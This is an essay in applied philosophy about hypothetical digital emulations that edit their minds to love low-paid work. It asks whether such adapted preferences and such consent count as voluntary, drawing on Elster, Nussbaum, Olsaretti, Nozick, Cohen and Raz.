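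A hypothetical digital worker keeps accounts for a living and loves painting. Her hardware costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day. At first accountants earn $6 an hour, so she covers this by working for 8 hours, and she sleeps for 8 and paints for much of the rest. Then copying pushes the wage down to $4. She now has to work for 12 hours, and she is too tired to paint in the 4 left after work and sleep. She misses painting badly, so she buys an edit that replaces her love of it with a love of accounting. Afterwards she says sincerely that she is glad she did.

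### The fox and the painter

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster introduced the idea of adaptive preferences with Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He used the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. By the same measure, once the painter has had her edit, she loses nothing if her wage leaves her no time for painting.

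Elster uses "adaptive preference" only for changes in what a person wants that happen without her control or awareness. He contrasts these with character planning, in which a person knows her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them. Instead of disparaging what she can't have, as the fox does with the grapes, a planner more often learns to value what is available.

The painter knew why she wanted the edit and bought it on purpose, so her love of work may not be an adaptive preference on Elster's account. Her preference would count as adaptive on that account if she had never bought the edit but, after a few years of 12-hour days, had found herself saying that painting was always a bit self-indulgent.

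These verdicts are odd because Elster's account objects to the change that is more likely to be reversed. Elster thinks adaptive preferences are usually reversible, like those of somebody who prefers the city while living there and the country after moving out. If wages recovered, the painter who had talked herself out of painting might well take it up again, but the edited painter would not unless somebody reversed the edit.

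He also offers a test based on freedom. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it and is free not to, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. The painter can't pass this test, because she stops running if she gives up accounting. Failing it does not prove that necessity shaped her love of accounting, only that the test can't rule it out. (Whether she was forced to buy the edit is a separate question.)

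### Influences that have to stay hidden

Awareness can't be all that matters, since people seldom plan to feel hungry or sleepy and nobody thinks less of those desires. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) proposes that the problem is covert influence, meaning an influence that could explain the preference only if it were hidden from the person.

One of his examples is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience want ice cream in the interval and suppose they want it for the taste. If they find out about the frames, they will either think of an independent reason to have one or come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on sincerely calling the grapes sour once he realises that his only reason for thinking so is that they are out of reach.

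Nothing about the painter's edit needs to be hidden from her. She can say that she loves accounting because she bought an edit when wages fell, and still love it. In a footnote, Colburn allows that a person might plan her own character by hiring a master of covert techniques, since her decision to hire him would not be covert. The painter can't observe the brain circuits that her edit changes, but the edit seems to fall under the same allowance.

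He concludes only that such planning can support a person's autonomy if, on reflection, she would think well of the character she is trying to acquire. But the painter may have thought a life of ledgers was a poor one and only wanted to stop missing her evenings. Colburn mentions that the philosopher David Zimmerman doubts Elster can distinguish character planning from what Zimmerman calls self-abnegation, in which someone with very few options consciously sets out to eliminate the desires that make her unhappy. The painter illustrates this problem, because her case would be sad even if she could give a full and honest account of what she was doing.

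### Content with very little

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers surveyed people near Calcutta about their health. Among widowers, 45.6% called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were especially deprived in health and nutrition. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that satisfaction is an inadequate basis for social choices, because people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction with it.

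In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum (2000) retells Sen's example and points out that it is broader than Elster's. Elster's fox once wanted the grapes, but someone brought up to expect poor health may never have wanted better health.

Nussbaum also thinks Elster condemns too many adapted preferences. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to fly like birds. Most people drop such wishes when they find out what they can do, usually without deliberate planning, and are better off for it. She contrasts this with Jayamma, an Indian woman who did not complain when a brick kiln paid women less than men for heavier work. In Nussbaum's view, Jayamma had adjusted to the loss of something she had a right to. Nussbaum therefore judges adapted preferences by their content, and she thinks nobody can identify the bad ones without a theory of which goods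 people are entitled to.

Such a theory would probably treat painting like opera, and there is nothing wrong with loving accounting. But the edit has also made the painter content to work 12 hours a day with no free evenings. If people have a right to some free time, her contentment is suspect even if she acquired it deliberately. The same edit would seem much less suspect if she had bought it at the old wage and spent her evenings with friends.

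Nussbaum never defines adaptive preferences exactly. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, tries to reconstruct a definition from her examples. On the broadest version, a preference is adaptive if it reflects a failure to recognise the value of something on Nussbaum's list of central human goods. The examples suggest a narrower version, in which unjust deprivation must also have caused that failure. A born workaholic who has never cared for evenings off might have an adaptive preference on the first version but not on the second.

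Terlazzo objects that a government can be disrespectful even if it forces nobody to live by the list, because it refuses to recognise the value of preferences that conflict with the list. The painter thought about her situation, which many people don't do before choosing a career, so she might resent being told that her contentment doesn't count.

The philosopher Serene Khader tries to answer this sort of complaint by treating people with adaptive preferences as reasonable agents with bad options. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she sets three conditions for calling a preference adaptive. The preference must be inconsistent with basic flourishing. The person must have formed it in circumstances that don't favour flourishing. And it must be plausible that she could be persuaded to change it if she examined it and experienced better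 circumstances.

The painter's 12-hour days at a subsistence wage meet the second condition, and her contentment with them may meet the first. But if the edit is so thorough that neither argument nor a higher wage would ever change her preference, it fails the third condition and is not adaptive by this definition. A preference produced by a weaker edit, which she might later reconsider, would qualify. Khader was writing about women in poor countries, whose preferences had not been engineered to be permanent, so she had no reason to consider this case. Her definition would need to be revised before it could be applied to edited minds, perhaps by asking what the painter could have been persuaded of before the edit.

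Khader also warns against mistaking a choice for a preference. People who take the best of several bad options may still want something else. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) defends judging people's welfare by their preferences on related grounds, arguing that the usual criticism relies on a questionable idea of what a preference is. The painter is an easy case for this defence before her edit. She chose to work 12 hours a day but would have preferred to paint, so a utilitarian could count her unmet want. After the edit, she prefers the work she had only chosen before, so there is no unmet want to count.

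Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, separates adaptive preferences that mislead about a person's own interests from those that mislead about just policy. The painter's love of accounting may be a good guide to what would please her now. As a present from a friend, a difficult set of accounts would be better than a box of paints. But her love of the work is a much worse guide to whether $4 an hour is fair.

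### If she approves on reflection

Some philosophers defend adapted preferences more generally. Almost everyone's preferences, including those about food and careers, depend on what was available to them, so it would be strange to call them all irrational. On this view, an adapted preference is as good a reason for action as any other preference if the person endorses it on reflection.

There is a case for trusting what people say about their own lives. Able-bodied people sometimes assume that disabled people who say their lives are going well have merely adapted to having no better option. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preference, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, justifies dismissing disabled people as a group when they describe their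 lives. Anyone who discounts the painter's opinion likewise owes her a reason that applies to her in particular.

Unfortunately there is one. She passes the test of reflection easily, but she does her reflecting with a mind that the edit has changed.

### What her approval is worth

People often decide what to do by predicting whether they will be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she knew she would be glad the next day. This looks like good reasoning. But suppose a drug would lead her to make terrible choices and leave her happy with them and glad she had taken it. Her gladness would be unreasonable, so it would not be a reason to take the drug.

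The painter's gladness need not be unreasonable in this way, since she may understand her situation well. Harman has a closer case, in which somebody thinks about joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She likes to challenge authority and doesn't mind being a little lazy. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value these changes. Harman argues that expecting to value them is not a good reason to join either. In some of Harman's other cases, people can expect to be glad whichever option they choose, so the same reasoning would support both acting and not acting. The painter may be in this position too if, without the edit, she would have been glad that she still loved painting.

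A little probability shows how much approval can prove. Let p be the chance, before anyone hears from the buyer, that an edit of this kind leaves her better off. Let a be the chance that she approves if it does, and b the chance that she approves if it leaves her worse off. Once she has said that she approves, the chance that she is better off is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose an edit has a 50% chance of benefiting a worker. If 90% of the people who benefit approve of the edit, and 30% of those it harms also approve, then her approval raises the chance that she benefited to 75%. But if the edit itself makes everyone approve of it, whether it benefits or harms them, then her approval leaves the chance at 50%, even if she is sincere.

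A utilitarian could answer that how well the painter's life goes depends only on whether she gets what she wants, so her approval isn't evidence of anything further. On this view she is better off, but so is a worker whose employer installs the same love of accounting overnight without asking. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable needs to consider more than the wants people end up with.

Her approval does show that the edit has worked and that she no longer misses painting, which is a relief. It would be stronger evidence that her new life is good if the edit had changed only her tastes and not the standards by which she judges a life. Suppose she has always thought a good life needs close friends and some variety. If she still thinks so and approves of her new life, her approval is some evidence, because she could have judged that life to be bad. A firm could spoil this evidence by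 testing a thousand versions of the edit and selling only those that left people pleased, since some of these would please people by lowering their standards rather than by improving their lives.

Emulation also allows a comparison that humans can't make. If somebody saved the painter's state before the edit, they could start an unedited copy and show her how the edited one lives. The unedited copy still loves painting, so her disapproval would be no more neutral than the edited copy's approval. Her approval would count for more, though she might only mean that the edit was the best option at $4 an hour. It would be more revealing to ask whether she would have chosen the edit if the wage had been $6. If not, she wanted it because of the wage and not because she thought accounting was the better thing to love.

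Testimony from other buyers is less helpful. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rely on what others say about the value of the experience. She also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist. The objection would be stronger against accountants who have all had the same edit, since the edit could have directly made them glad they had it.

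### How education differs from an edit

Ordinary upbringing also influences whether people later approve of it. A child who practises the piano for ten years usually ends up glad that her parents insisted, partly because the lessons shaped what she values. If this influence makes her approval worthless, then hardly anyone's opinion of their own life is worth much.

Education can produce adaptive preferences even if it is slower or gentler than an edit. John Stuart Mill, whom Nussbaum quotes, wrote that men wanted in a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one", and that they used the whole force of education to get one. That training took years, and the preferences it produced are among the standard examples of adaptive preferences.

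Consent doesn't favour education either. Children rarely choose their schools, whereas the painter chose her edit. (Minds that somebody creates already loving work would have chosen nothing at all.)

Colburn's idea of covert influence does better because it separates teaching from some kinds of manipulation. Piano lessons still work when the teacher explains what they are for, whereas the cinema's hidden frames don't work if the audience is told about them. But the painter's edit also still works when fully disclosed, so Colburn's idea doesn't distinguish it from the piano lessons.

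The difference between education and editing that seems to hold up is that pupils can judge their education a failure. Many children take piano lessons and hate them to the end. Those who come to love the piano can usually point to something in the music that they couldn't hear before. Because they could have said so if they had found nothing there, their approval is some evidence that the piano is worth learning. If an edit directly fixes a worker's approval of accounting, the worker will approve of it whether it is fascinating or dreary, so the approval is not evidence that accounting is worth doing.

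This is a difference of degree. A strict enough upbringing leaves a child little room to disagree, and an edit that only made the painter curious about accounting for a month would leave her plenty. The difference concerns what her approval proves, not whether the edit was good for her. An edit that guaranteed her approval might still have improved her life, but other people would need better evidence than her word for it.

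### Do workers get used to bad jobs?

Some workers already say they are satisfied with jobs that look bad from outside. Cleaning is arduous, pays badly and often involves unusual hours. Yet in *Job Satisfaction and Bad Jobs*, Léné (2019) analysed a large, representative survey of French workers and found that cleaners were significantly more satisfied than other employees, even after controlling for many other factors. Léné suggests that the cleaners' work histories had lowered their expectations.

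Brown, Charlwood and colleagues (2019), in *Job Quality and the Economics of New Labour*, found a similar pattern in Britain. Workers near the bottom and top of the pay scale were more satisfied than those in the middle. They conclude that many people who report satisfaction are making the best of a bad situation.

But a worker can say she is satisfied without having come to love her job. Spencer (2014), in *Conceptualising Work in Economics*, lists several reasons why such answers mislead. Workers may have expected little, be comparing the job with unemployment, think that work is normally unpleasant, or have adapted to bad conditions. Only adaptation clearly involves a change in what people want.

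Interviews suggest that comparison explains much of workers' satisfaction with low wages. In *Satisfaits malgré de bas salaires*, Sardadvar draws on interviews with cleaners in Austria, waste collectors in Bulgaria and care workers in Italy. The workers described their low wages as better than nothing, better than before, better than in the country they came from, or a useful contribution to the family income. Sardadvar concludes that they had lowered their aspirations. Their remarks don't sound much like those of the edited painter, who would choose accounting over anything else.

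Sorting could also produce some of this contentment. Böckerman and Ilmakunnas (2009) found that workers dissatisfied because of adverse conditions were more likely to look for another job, and that this search was linked to changing jobs. If the unhappiest cleaners leave, a survey of those who remain will find them fairly content even if nobody has adapted. A survey taken at one moment therefore can't show whether workers were converted, by adapting, or displaced, by leaving.

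Studies that follow the same people over time are better for this purpose, and they show that people adapt to some changes. Chadi and Hetschko (2014) cite two studies of British workers in which satisfaction peaked in a new job and then declined. *Does self-employment really raise job satisfaction?* (2015) found that self-employment had no specific long-term effect once the analysis allowed for anticipation and adaptation. But these people were adapting to changes they had probably wanted.

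The evidence on hardship is different. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2014) used data on almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Their life satisfaction fell when they were poor, and there was little sign that they got used to it as poverty continued. Spencer cites research finding that people who became self-employed because they had no better option remained relatively dissatisfied. British workers as a whole did not simply adjust to harder work in the 1990s either. Brown and colleagues report that as stress and effort rose, average job satisfaction fell from 5.53 in 1992 to 5.34 in 1999 on a scale from 1 to 7.

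Human workers therefore seem to lower their expectations more readily than they learn to love hardship. An unedited emulation would probably do the same, which is why she or her employer might pay for an edit. Incomplete adaptation is useful, though, because people who are still somewhat dissatisfied can act when conditions allow. In a desert village in Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had not considered themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. They then began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. If a similar programme told the edited painter that her ancestors had evenings and weekends, she would probably be interested but return to her accounts without demanding the same.

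## Chosen or forced: consent when refusal means losing one's living

The painter who replaced her love of painting with a love of accounting bought the edit herself, and nobody threatened or deceived her. But her wage had fallen by a third, and she would have stopped running if she had given up accounting. Philosophers disagree about whether such a choice is voluntary. The answer does not depend on whether her new preference is good, since both free and forced choices can turn out well or badly for the person who makes them.

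Suppose four emulations could each have an edit that would let them work 18 hours a day and enjoy it. Each one's hardware costs $48 a day. A lawyer with large savings buys the edit out of curiosity. A translator has no savings, and her unedited work no longer pays for her hardware, so her computer's owner will switch her off unless she takes the edit. A surgeon also earns too little to pay for hardware, but has saved enough to retire at a thousandth of normal speed. A programmer belongs to a clan whose council has decided that all its copies will have the edit.

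### Nozick and the last couple to marry

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that a person can choose voluntarily even if all the other options are terrible. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that whether a choice is voluntary depends on what limits the options. Someone who would prefer to fly unaided still walks voluntarily, because only nature prevents him from flying. If other people have limited someone's options, the choice is involuntary only if they had no right to act as they did.

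Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the other 25. Nozick thinks they still marry voluntarily, because the others were entitled to marry as they did. He says the same of a worker who must work or starve, provided that the people whose choices left him in this position acted voluntarily and within their rights.

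The translator's clients have moved to translators who agreed to work for less, and the owner of the computer she runs on wants the rent. If the clients, the other translators and the owner all acted within their rights, then on Nozick's account she accepts the edit voluntarily.

But this makes the answer depend on events she may know nothing about. Hanson expects most emulations to fear that somebody will steal a copy of their minds and enslave it. If the cheaper translators are slaves copied from a stolen file, then people who had no right to do so have narrowed her options, and her edit is involuntary. If they are free, her edit is voluntary, even though she makes the same choice for the same reasons.

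The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar objection in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). If being forced depended on other people's rights, a justly imprisoned criminal would not be forced to stay in prison. Matt Zwolinski, in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), adds that this approach presupposes that property rights are just, so nobody can defend those rights by arguing that market exchange is voluntary.

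For emulations, it is not even clear what those rights would be. Libertarians believe that people own their bodies and that a landlord may evict a tenant who doesn't pay. The translator's rented computer resembles both a body and a lodging, and its owner may switch her off if she doesn't pay only if it counts as her lodging rather than her body.

### When every alternative is unacceptable

Cohen thought that a history of market transactions has left most people forced to work for some person or group. In a passage from *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that the website On Work reproduces, he grants that modern capitalist law, unlike the law of a slave state, entitles everyone to work for no one, but says that most people lack the means to use this right.

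By this reasoning the translator is forced to work, but she is forced to take the edit only if nobody will hire her without it. Suppose one publisher still has one job for an unedited translator, and a thousand translators could apply. In a similar example from Cohen's 1983 paper, ten people are locked in a room with a key that only one of them can use to leave. Each is free to leave as long as the others don't try, but they are not free to leave together. Likewise, any one of the thousand translators could keep her mind as it is, but they couldn't all do so.

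The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti offers a more exact definition in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) and later work. A choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she believes her alternatives are unacceptable. Olsaretti distinguishes voluntariness from freedom, which requires only that nobody prevents the person from acting. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave because nobody would stop her, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the way. Wendy is not free to leave her city, which has a fence that nobody can cross, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there and wouldn't leave anyway.

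The translator resembles Daisy. She is free to refuse the edit but takes it because she would otherwise be switched off. A saved copy of her file would help her little unless somebody later had a reason to restart her, which is less likely because edited translators would be cheaper.

A translator who has wanted the edit for years and would buy it even with a secure income takes it voluntarily. Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that, on this definition, a person who would do the same job if she had acceptable alternatives does it voluntarily, even if she would starve without it. Two translators can therefore buy the same edit, one voluntarily and the other not. An employer might be unable to tell which is which, and each translator might not know whether her own choice was voluntary.

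Under this definition, disliking an alternative doesn't make it unacceptable. Somebody at a party who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still chooses it voluntarily. Olsaretti's examples of unacceptable alternatives involve going without basic needs such as food or shelter, and an emulation needs hardware at least as much as a person needs those.

A person's beliefs about her alternatives also matter. Colburn imagines a bank manager who opens the safe because a robber points a gun at her. The gun is empty, but she doesn't know that, so she acts non-voluntarily although she could safely have refused. Similarly, if the translator's clan has a fund for members who can't find work and nobody has told her about it, she still takes the edit non-voluntarily. An employer who wanted her free consent would have to tell her about the fund, even though it might then lose her.

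A further difficulty is that whether a choice counts as voluntary can depend on when it is made. Colburn considers a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol to avoid an early death. He thinks this choice is voluntary, because one more drink would probably not kill the drinker. Suppose the translator has savings for six months and buys the edit at once because she expects to need it. Refusing today would do her no serious harm, so by the same reasoning she buys it voluntarily. If she waits until the last day of her savings, her choice is no longer voluntary. It is strange that planning ahead should make her choice voluntary when the danger is the same.

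In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, the economist Anthony de Jasay objects to the whole approach, complaining that Olsaretti's workers are forced although nobody forces them. Olsaretti compares the worker who must sell his labour at any price with a gunman's victim because she focuses on the effect on the person choosing. De Jasay is right that the translator may have nobody to blame. But one reason people ask whether the translator consented is to judge how much her signature proves about what she wanted. If she signed to avoid being switched off, it proves little, whoever is to blame.

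### A threat, an offer or a hard bargain

In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and explains that it invalidates consent. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in his book *Coercion* (1987), classes a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave the person with less than she is morally owed, and as an offer if it would not.

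If an agency tells the translator that it will hire her only if she has the edit, it is making her an offer, unless it already owes her a job. If she has paid her rent and the owner of the computer she runs on says he will switch her off unless she has the edit, he is threatening her. If she hasn't paid, whether he is coercing her depends on whether she has a right to keep running.

An offer can still be exploitative. Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) examines deals in which one party takes unfair advantage of another although both gain and both consent. Suppose a translator earns $3 an hour and has daily costs of $48. Without the edit, she works 12 hours and earns $36, which is $12 too little. With it, she works 18 hours and earns $54, which leaves her $6. The only clinic that sells the edit can install it for almost nothing, but charges $5 a day for as long as she runs. The clinic exploits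 her by charging that much, even though it makes no threat. She accepts because the deal keeps her alive and leaves her a dollar a day.

Bornschein quotes a similar case from Olsaretti. A guide finds you lost in the desert and will lead you out only if you sign a contract to work for him at subsistence wages for ten years. Olsaretti thinks this is unjust because he sets his terms so that you are forced to accept them. Bornschein replies that you are forced because you are lost, which the guide did not cause. The clinic could make the same defence if it had nothing to do with the fall in wages, but the defence would be poor if the clinic had sold the edit to the translators who undercut her.

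Wertheimer tentatively suggests judging whether a price is fair by comparing it with the price a competitive market would set. If ten clinics sold the edit, its price might fall to a few cents and the exploitation would disappear. But by that standard, a subsistence wage set by competition is fair too. Cheaper edits would also lead more translators to buy them, which would push the wage down further. Exploitation is therefore only a small part of what might worry someone about the translator, and a well-run market could remove it without making her choice any more voluntary.

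A court that refused to enforce contracts made without an acceptable alternative could make the translator worse off. Bornschein argues that such a rule would keep very poor people poor, since nobody could rely on their agreements. The translator has to buy her edit on credit, and a clinic that couldn't collect the debt wouldn't install it, so she would be switched off. Bornschein also notes that a worker in a hazardous job isn't bound by an unfair contract if she can quit whenever she likes. The translator can quit her job, but she would still have the edit and might no longer want to reverse it.

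### Retiring at a thousandth of normal speed

Unlike any human worker, the surgeon could live on small savings by running more slowly. At $48 a day, a year at normal speed costs $17,520, and a year at a thousandth of that speed costs $17.52. If her savings earn 1% a year, $1,752, or about five weeks of her present costs, will keep her running indefinitely at the slower speed. She would experience about a week every 19 years, though it would feel like an ordinary week to her. Scott Alexander describes a similar arrangement on Slate Star Codex.

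A worker who can afford to leave has much more say over the terms on which she stays. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2024) argues that trade is voluntary only if people have an acceptable way out of it. It quotes Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, in which Milo Minderbinder charges so much for meals that the men have to hand over all their pay, and insists that this isn't coercion because they are free to starve. The paper proposes a basic income to give people an acceptable way out.

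Slow retirement is better than starving, but Hanson notes that a slow retiree can expect to live only as long as the civilisation around her remains stable. He thinks the era of emulations might last only a year or two, which the surgeon would experience as 9 to 18 hours. She would then die if the upheaval that ends the era destroyed her computer. Alexander thinks a nuclear war might come even sooner, after a couple of her subjective minutes.

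So on Olsaretti's definition, whether her decision to take the edit instead is voluntary may depend on how safe she thinks the data centre is. If she expects centuries of quiet reading there, she has an acceptable alternative and her choice is voluntary, but if she expects to be dead by tomorrow, she is hardly better off than the translator.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, would ask for more than one tolerable alternative. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that a person leads an autonomous life only if she has an adequate range of options, the mental abilities to choose among them, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He gives two examples of people who lack an adequate range. A man has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food but can decide only things like whether to eat now or later. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts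 her, so she never has time to think about anything but escape.

The translator's life is like that of Raz's hunted woman, since almost every decision she makes is about paying for her hardware. The surgeon would have more to do in retirement than his man in the pit, because she could still read, paint and enjoy virtual scenery. But a thousand days would pass for her friends during each of hers. They would be gone before she could finish a conversation, and she couldn't hold a job or join a project that ran at normal speed. If her only other option is to work 18 hours a day, Raz could deny that she has an adequate range of options, even if both lives are bearable.

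His account can also count against an edit that a person chooses freely. The curious lawyer has savings and could take up many occupations. If the edit leaves her unable to care about any work except contracts, she will have fewer real options afterwards. Olsaretti's definition gives no grounds for objecting to that loss, because it concerns only the decision itself.

Even the lawyer's curiosity might deserve scrutiny. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) suggests that consent is not fully effective if it depends on preferences people formed to avoid social punishment or because their society misinformed them. If everyone she knows treats unedited minds as backward, her interest in the edit could be an adaptive preference of this kind.

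### When the clan decides

The programmer's clan has 10,000 members, and its council has voted to edit them all. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people trust their families, and expects clans to negotiate their members' wages and manage their money. If the council has the edit installed in her overnight without asking her, she has made no choice that could be voluntary or involuntary. At most, she had agreed to let the council decide.

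She may have done so in an unusually strong sense. If the original programmer promised to accept the council's decisions before making her copies, every copy remembers making that promise. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, one reader proposed treating each clan of copies as a single citizen and letting it govern itself as it liked. The reader argued that even a dictatorial clan might be fair, because its members made their choices before they separated. A copy who complained that her clones oppressed her would almost be admitting that she would do the same to them.

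That argument is plausible on the day of copying, but it gets weaker as the copies lead different lives. Another commenter pointed out that copies vary by degrees, from exact duplicates to something more like children. After 20 years the programmer may have married and changed her mind about work, while most of the council has not. Her promise also covered decisions in general, and she may never have imagined this one. The proposal's author later suggested that copies who had changed enough could apply to leave, under a yearly quota.

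Whether she can leave also matters most on Cohen's and Olsaretti's accounts. If she could leave with her share of the clan's money and find work elsewhere, staying would count as accepting the edit. If members who leave lose everything, she is in the translator's position. She might also stay because the clan would fail without her and its other members would be switched off. Colburn counts harm to people whose well-being a person regards as her own, so if she cares about the other members in that way, the harm they would suffer may force her to stay.

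The table summarises how each account applies to the four.

| | Nozick | Cohen | Olsaretti | Raz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer with savings | Voluntary | Not forced | Voluntary | Autonomous, though the edit may reduce her later autonomy |
| Translator facing switch-off | Voluntary if others acted within their rights | Forced if nobody hires unedited workers | Not voluntary, unless she would have edited anyway | Not autonomous |
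| Surgeon who could retire | Voluntary on the same condition | Not forced if retirement is safe | Voluntary if she believes retirement is acceptable | Doubtful, since she has so few options |
| Programmer in a clan | Voluntary only if she agreed to be bound | Forced if she can't afford to leave | Not voluntary if she stays because leaving is unacceptable | Not autonomous if the council overrides her |

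### What people near subsistence would sign

Readers of *Superintelligence 18* also argued about how much poor emulations would consent to. One thought it fanciful that anyone would select workers for their willingness to donate everything to an employer, since employers would only need people willing to make copies of themselves that would earn low wages. Another replied that some people would agree to be copied with almost no assurance about the copy's fate, because they would not identify with it. This reader expected that once wages were low, others would consent to extensive modification of their minds "if the alternative is starvation", and that a promise not to leave them in abject pain would probably be enough to persuade them.

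Workers near subsistence have little money to donate, which was the reason given for thinking nobody would bother to change their motives. But an 18-hour day lowers a worker's break-even wage by a third, so even a worker with no savings has motives worth changing. The prediction that people would agree to the edits therefore seems right, but it depends on starvation being the alternative, so it doesn't show that they would agree voluntarily.

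The exchange continued with the claim that low pay is nothing like slavery, since most people in history were poor but did not live as slaves. This is a fair point about wages, but a poor farmer could go on resenting his landlord, while an edit might remove the translator's resentment along with her tiredness. Alexander thinks having someone else control your reward centre is more abject than slavery. If the translator consented to give an employer that control, the employer could make her consent to every later edit.

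### When one lawyer in a hundred says yes

The same readers discussed whether a society's values would protect it. One argued that the society that first built emulations would be the richest in history and would therefore take its ethics very seriously. This reader said that eugenics could already deliver some practical benefits, yet people find it more repugnant as they get richer. The reply was that what each of us would choose if we ruled the world differs from what we choose together "as the net result of our individual choices".

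Suppose a clinic offers the edit to 100 lawyers who all have savings. Ninety-nine refuse and one accepts, and every decision is voluntary on any of the four accounts. Investors then copy the edited lawyer and keep copying her copies. After ten doublings there are 1,024 edited lawyers, and the 99 who refused are 9% of the profession, even if all of them are still running. After four more doublings, they are 0.6%.

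The 100 lawyers might have rejected this outcome for their profession by 99 to 1 if they had voted on it, but there was no vote. Each could decide only about her own mind, and the one lawyer who accepted was copied despite the 99 refusals. Franklin-Hall (2025), in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, discusses a similar complaint by the philosopher Waheed Hussain, that markets draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgement. The 99 lawyers did use their judgement, but it had no effect on what their profession became.

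This can happen even if the majority copy themselves too. In one commenter's example, everyone makes one copy of themselves a year, but 1% of people also make an extra copy every ten years. That difference makes the 1% a majority in less than a century.

The 99 lawyers could sign a contract not to edit themselves, but that would not help unless the other lawyer signed too. Nozick considers a similar problem with charity, where people are willing to give only if others do. He suggests that they agree to give on condition that the others who sign also give, and leave out anyone who refuses. That works because each gift still helps somebody when a few people give nothing, but a pact against editing fails if even one person who can supply the whole market stays out.

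### Has anyone been wronged?

A defender of the edited lawyer can argue that no one has grounds for complaint. She wanted the edit, her investors risked their own money, and her copies may be glad to exist. The 99 others have lost clients, but they never had a right to keep them. Nozick's theory supports this defence, because he accepts any distribution of property that arises from a just starting point through legitimate steps. In his best-known example, the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain becomes rich because a million fans each choose to pay 25 cents extra to watch him, while people who stay at home still have everything they had before.

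Cohen replied that what people can do with their share depends on what others have. A fan who stayed at home has as much money as before, but Chamberlain may now have a good deal of power over him. The lawyers have a stronger complaint of this kind, because they still have all their skills but can no longer earn enough from them to pay for the hardware they run on.

The later lawyers' choices are also less voluntary than the first lawyer's. She bought the edit when she could easily have refused it. Once her copies have brought the fee down to $3 an hour, a lawyer without savings must have the edit or be switched off. On Nozick's account, if every step is legitimate, the last lawyer to edit herself does so as voluntarily as the first. On Olsaretti's account, the edits stop being voluntary at some point, even if nobody has acted wrongly. In that case the last lawyer has no complaint against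 the first, but she may have one against a government that could have kept an acceptable alternative open but did not. Olsaretti thinks such considerations support regulation and a public safety net.

The defender can also question why the original 99 should have had a veto. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, Hanson compares people who reject the future he describes to parents who disown a child. He accepts that disowning it might be right, but advises them to study the child's life first, in case the value they think it has betrayed is only an opinion they could revise. Foragers despised farming, but most of us are glad they could not prevent it.

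The 99 lawyers should probably take this advice, since they may be wrong about how an edited life feels. But if the lawyers voted again, the edited ones would win by 1,024 to 99, and that result would give the others no reason to think they had been mistaken. Only 100 lawyers ever decided whether to have the edit, and investors could have made a million copies of the one who accepted as easily as a thousand.

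## Copies who love work and never chose to

The one lawyer in a hundred who accepted the edit remembers reading a form, thinking it over and signing. Her 1,023 copies remember this too, although none of them existed at the time and each woke up already loving contracts. Most edited workers would be copies like these.

Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over the similar question of whether it is ethical to build artificial minds that want to serve people. Their usual example is a robot that loves laundry. Some of their arguments also apply to copies of an edited human, but others depend on the robot having had no earlier life.

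### What the copy remembers

Suppose a digital lawyer chooses to be edited to love her work, and a firm copies her a few minutes after the edit. The lawyer and the copy remember the same deliberation, and both descend from the woman who agreed to the edit. If the decision still belongs to the lawyer afterward, it seems to belong to the copy too. Even if the copy is a new person who only seems to remember deciding, the decision came from the character she inherited, so it is not foreign to her in the way a stranger's decision would be.

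But the lawyer could afford to stop working when she chose the edit. Say she had savings of $100,000, enough to run her for more than five years. If she split the money equally among all 1,024 edited lawyers, each would get about $98, enough for two days of hardware. A copy therefore remembers choosing to love contracts, but she now needs the work to keep running, and she never chose that.

The memory can also go out of date. A firm might start a new copy from the same file every morning for twenty years. Each copy would think she had signed the form the day before, even if the fee for her work had since fallen to $3 an hour.

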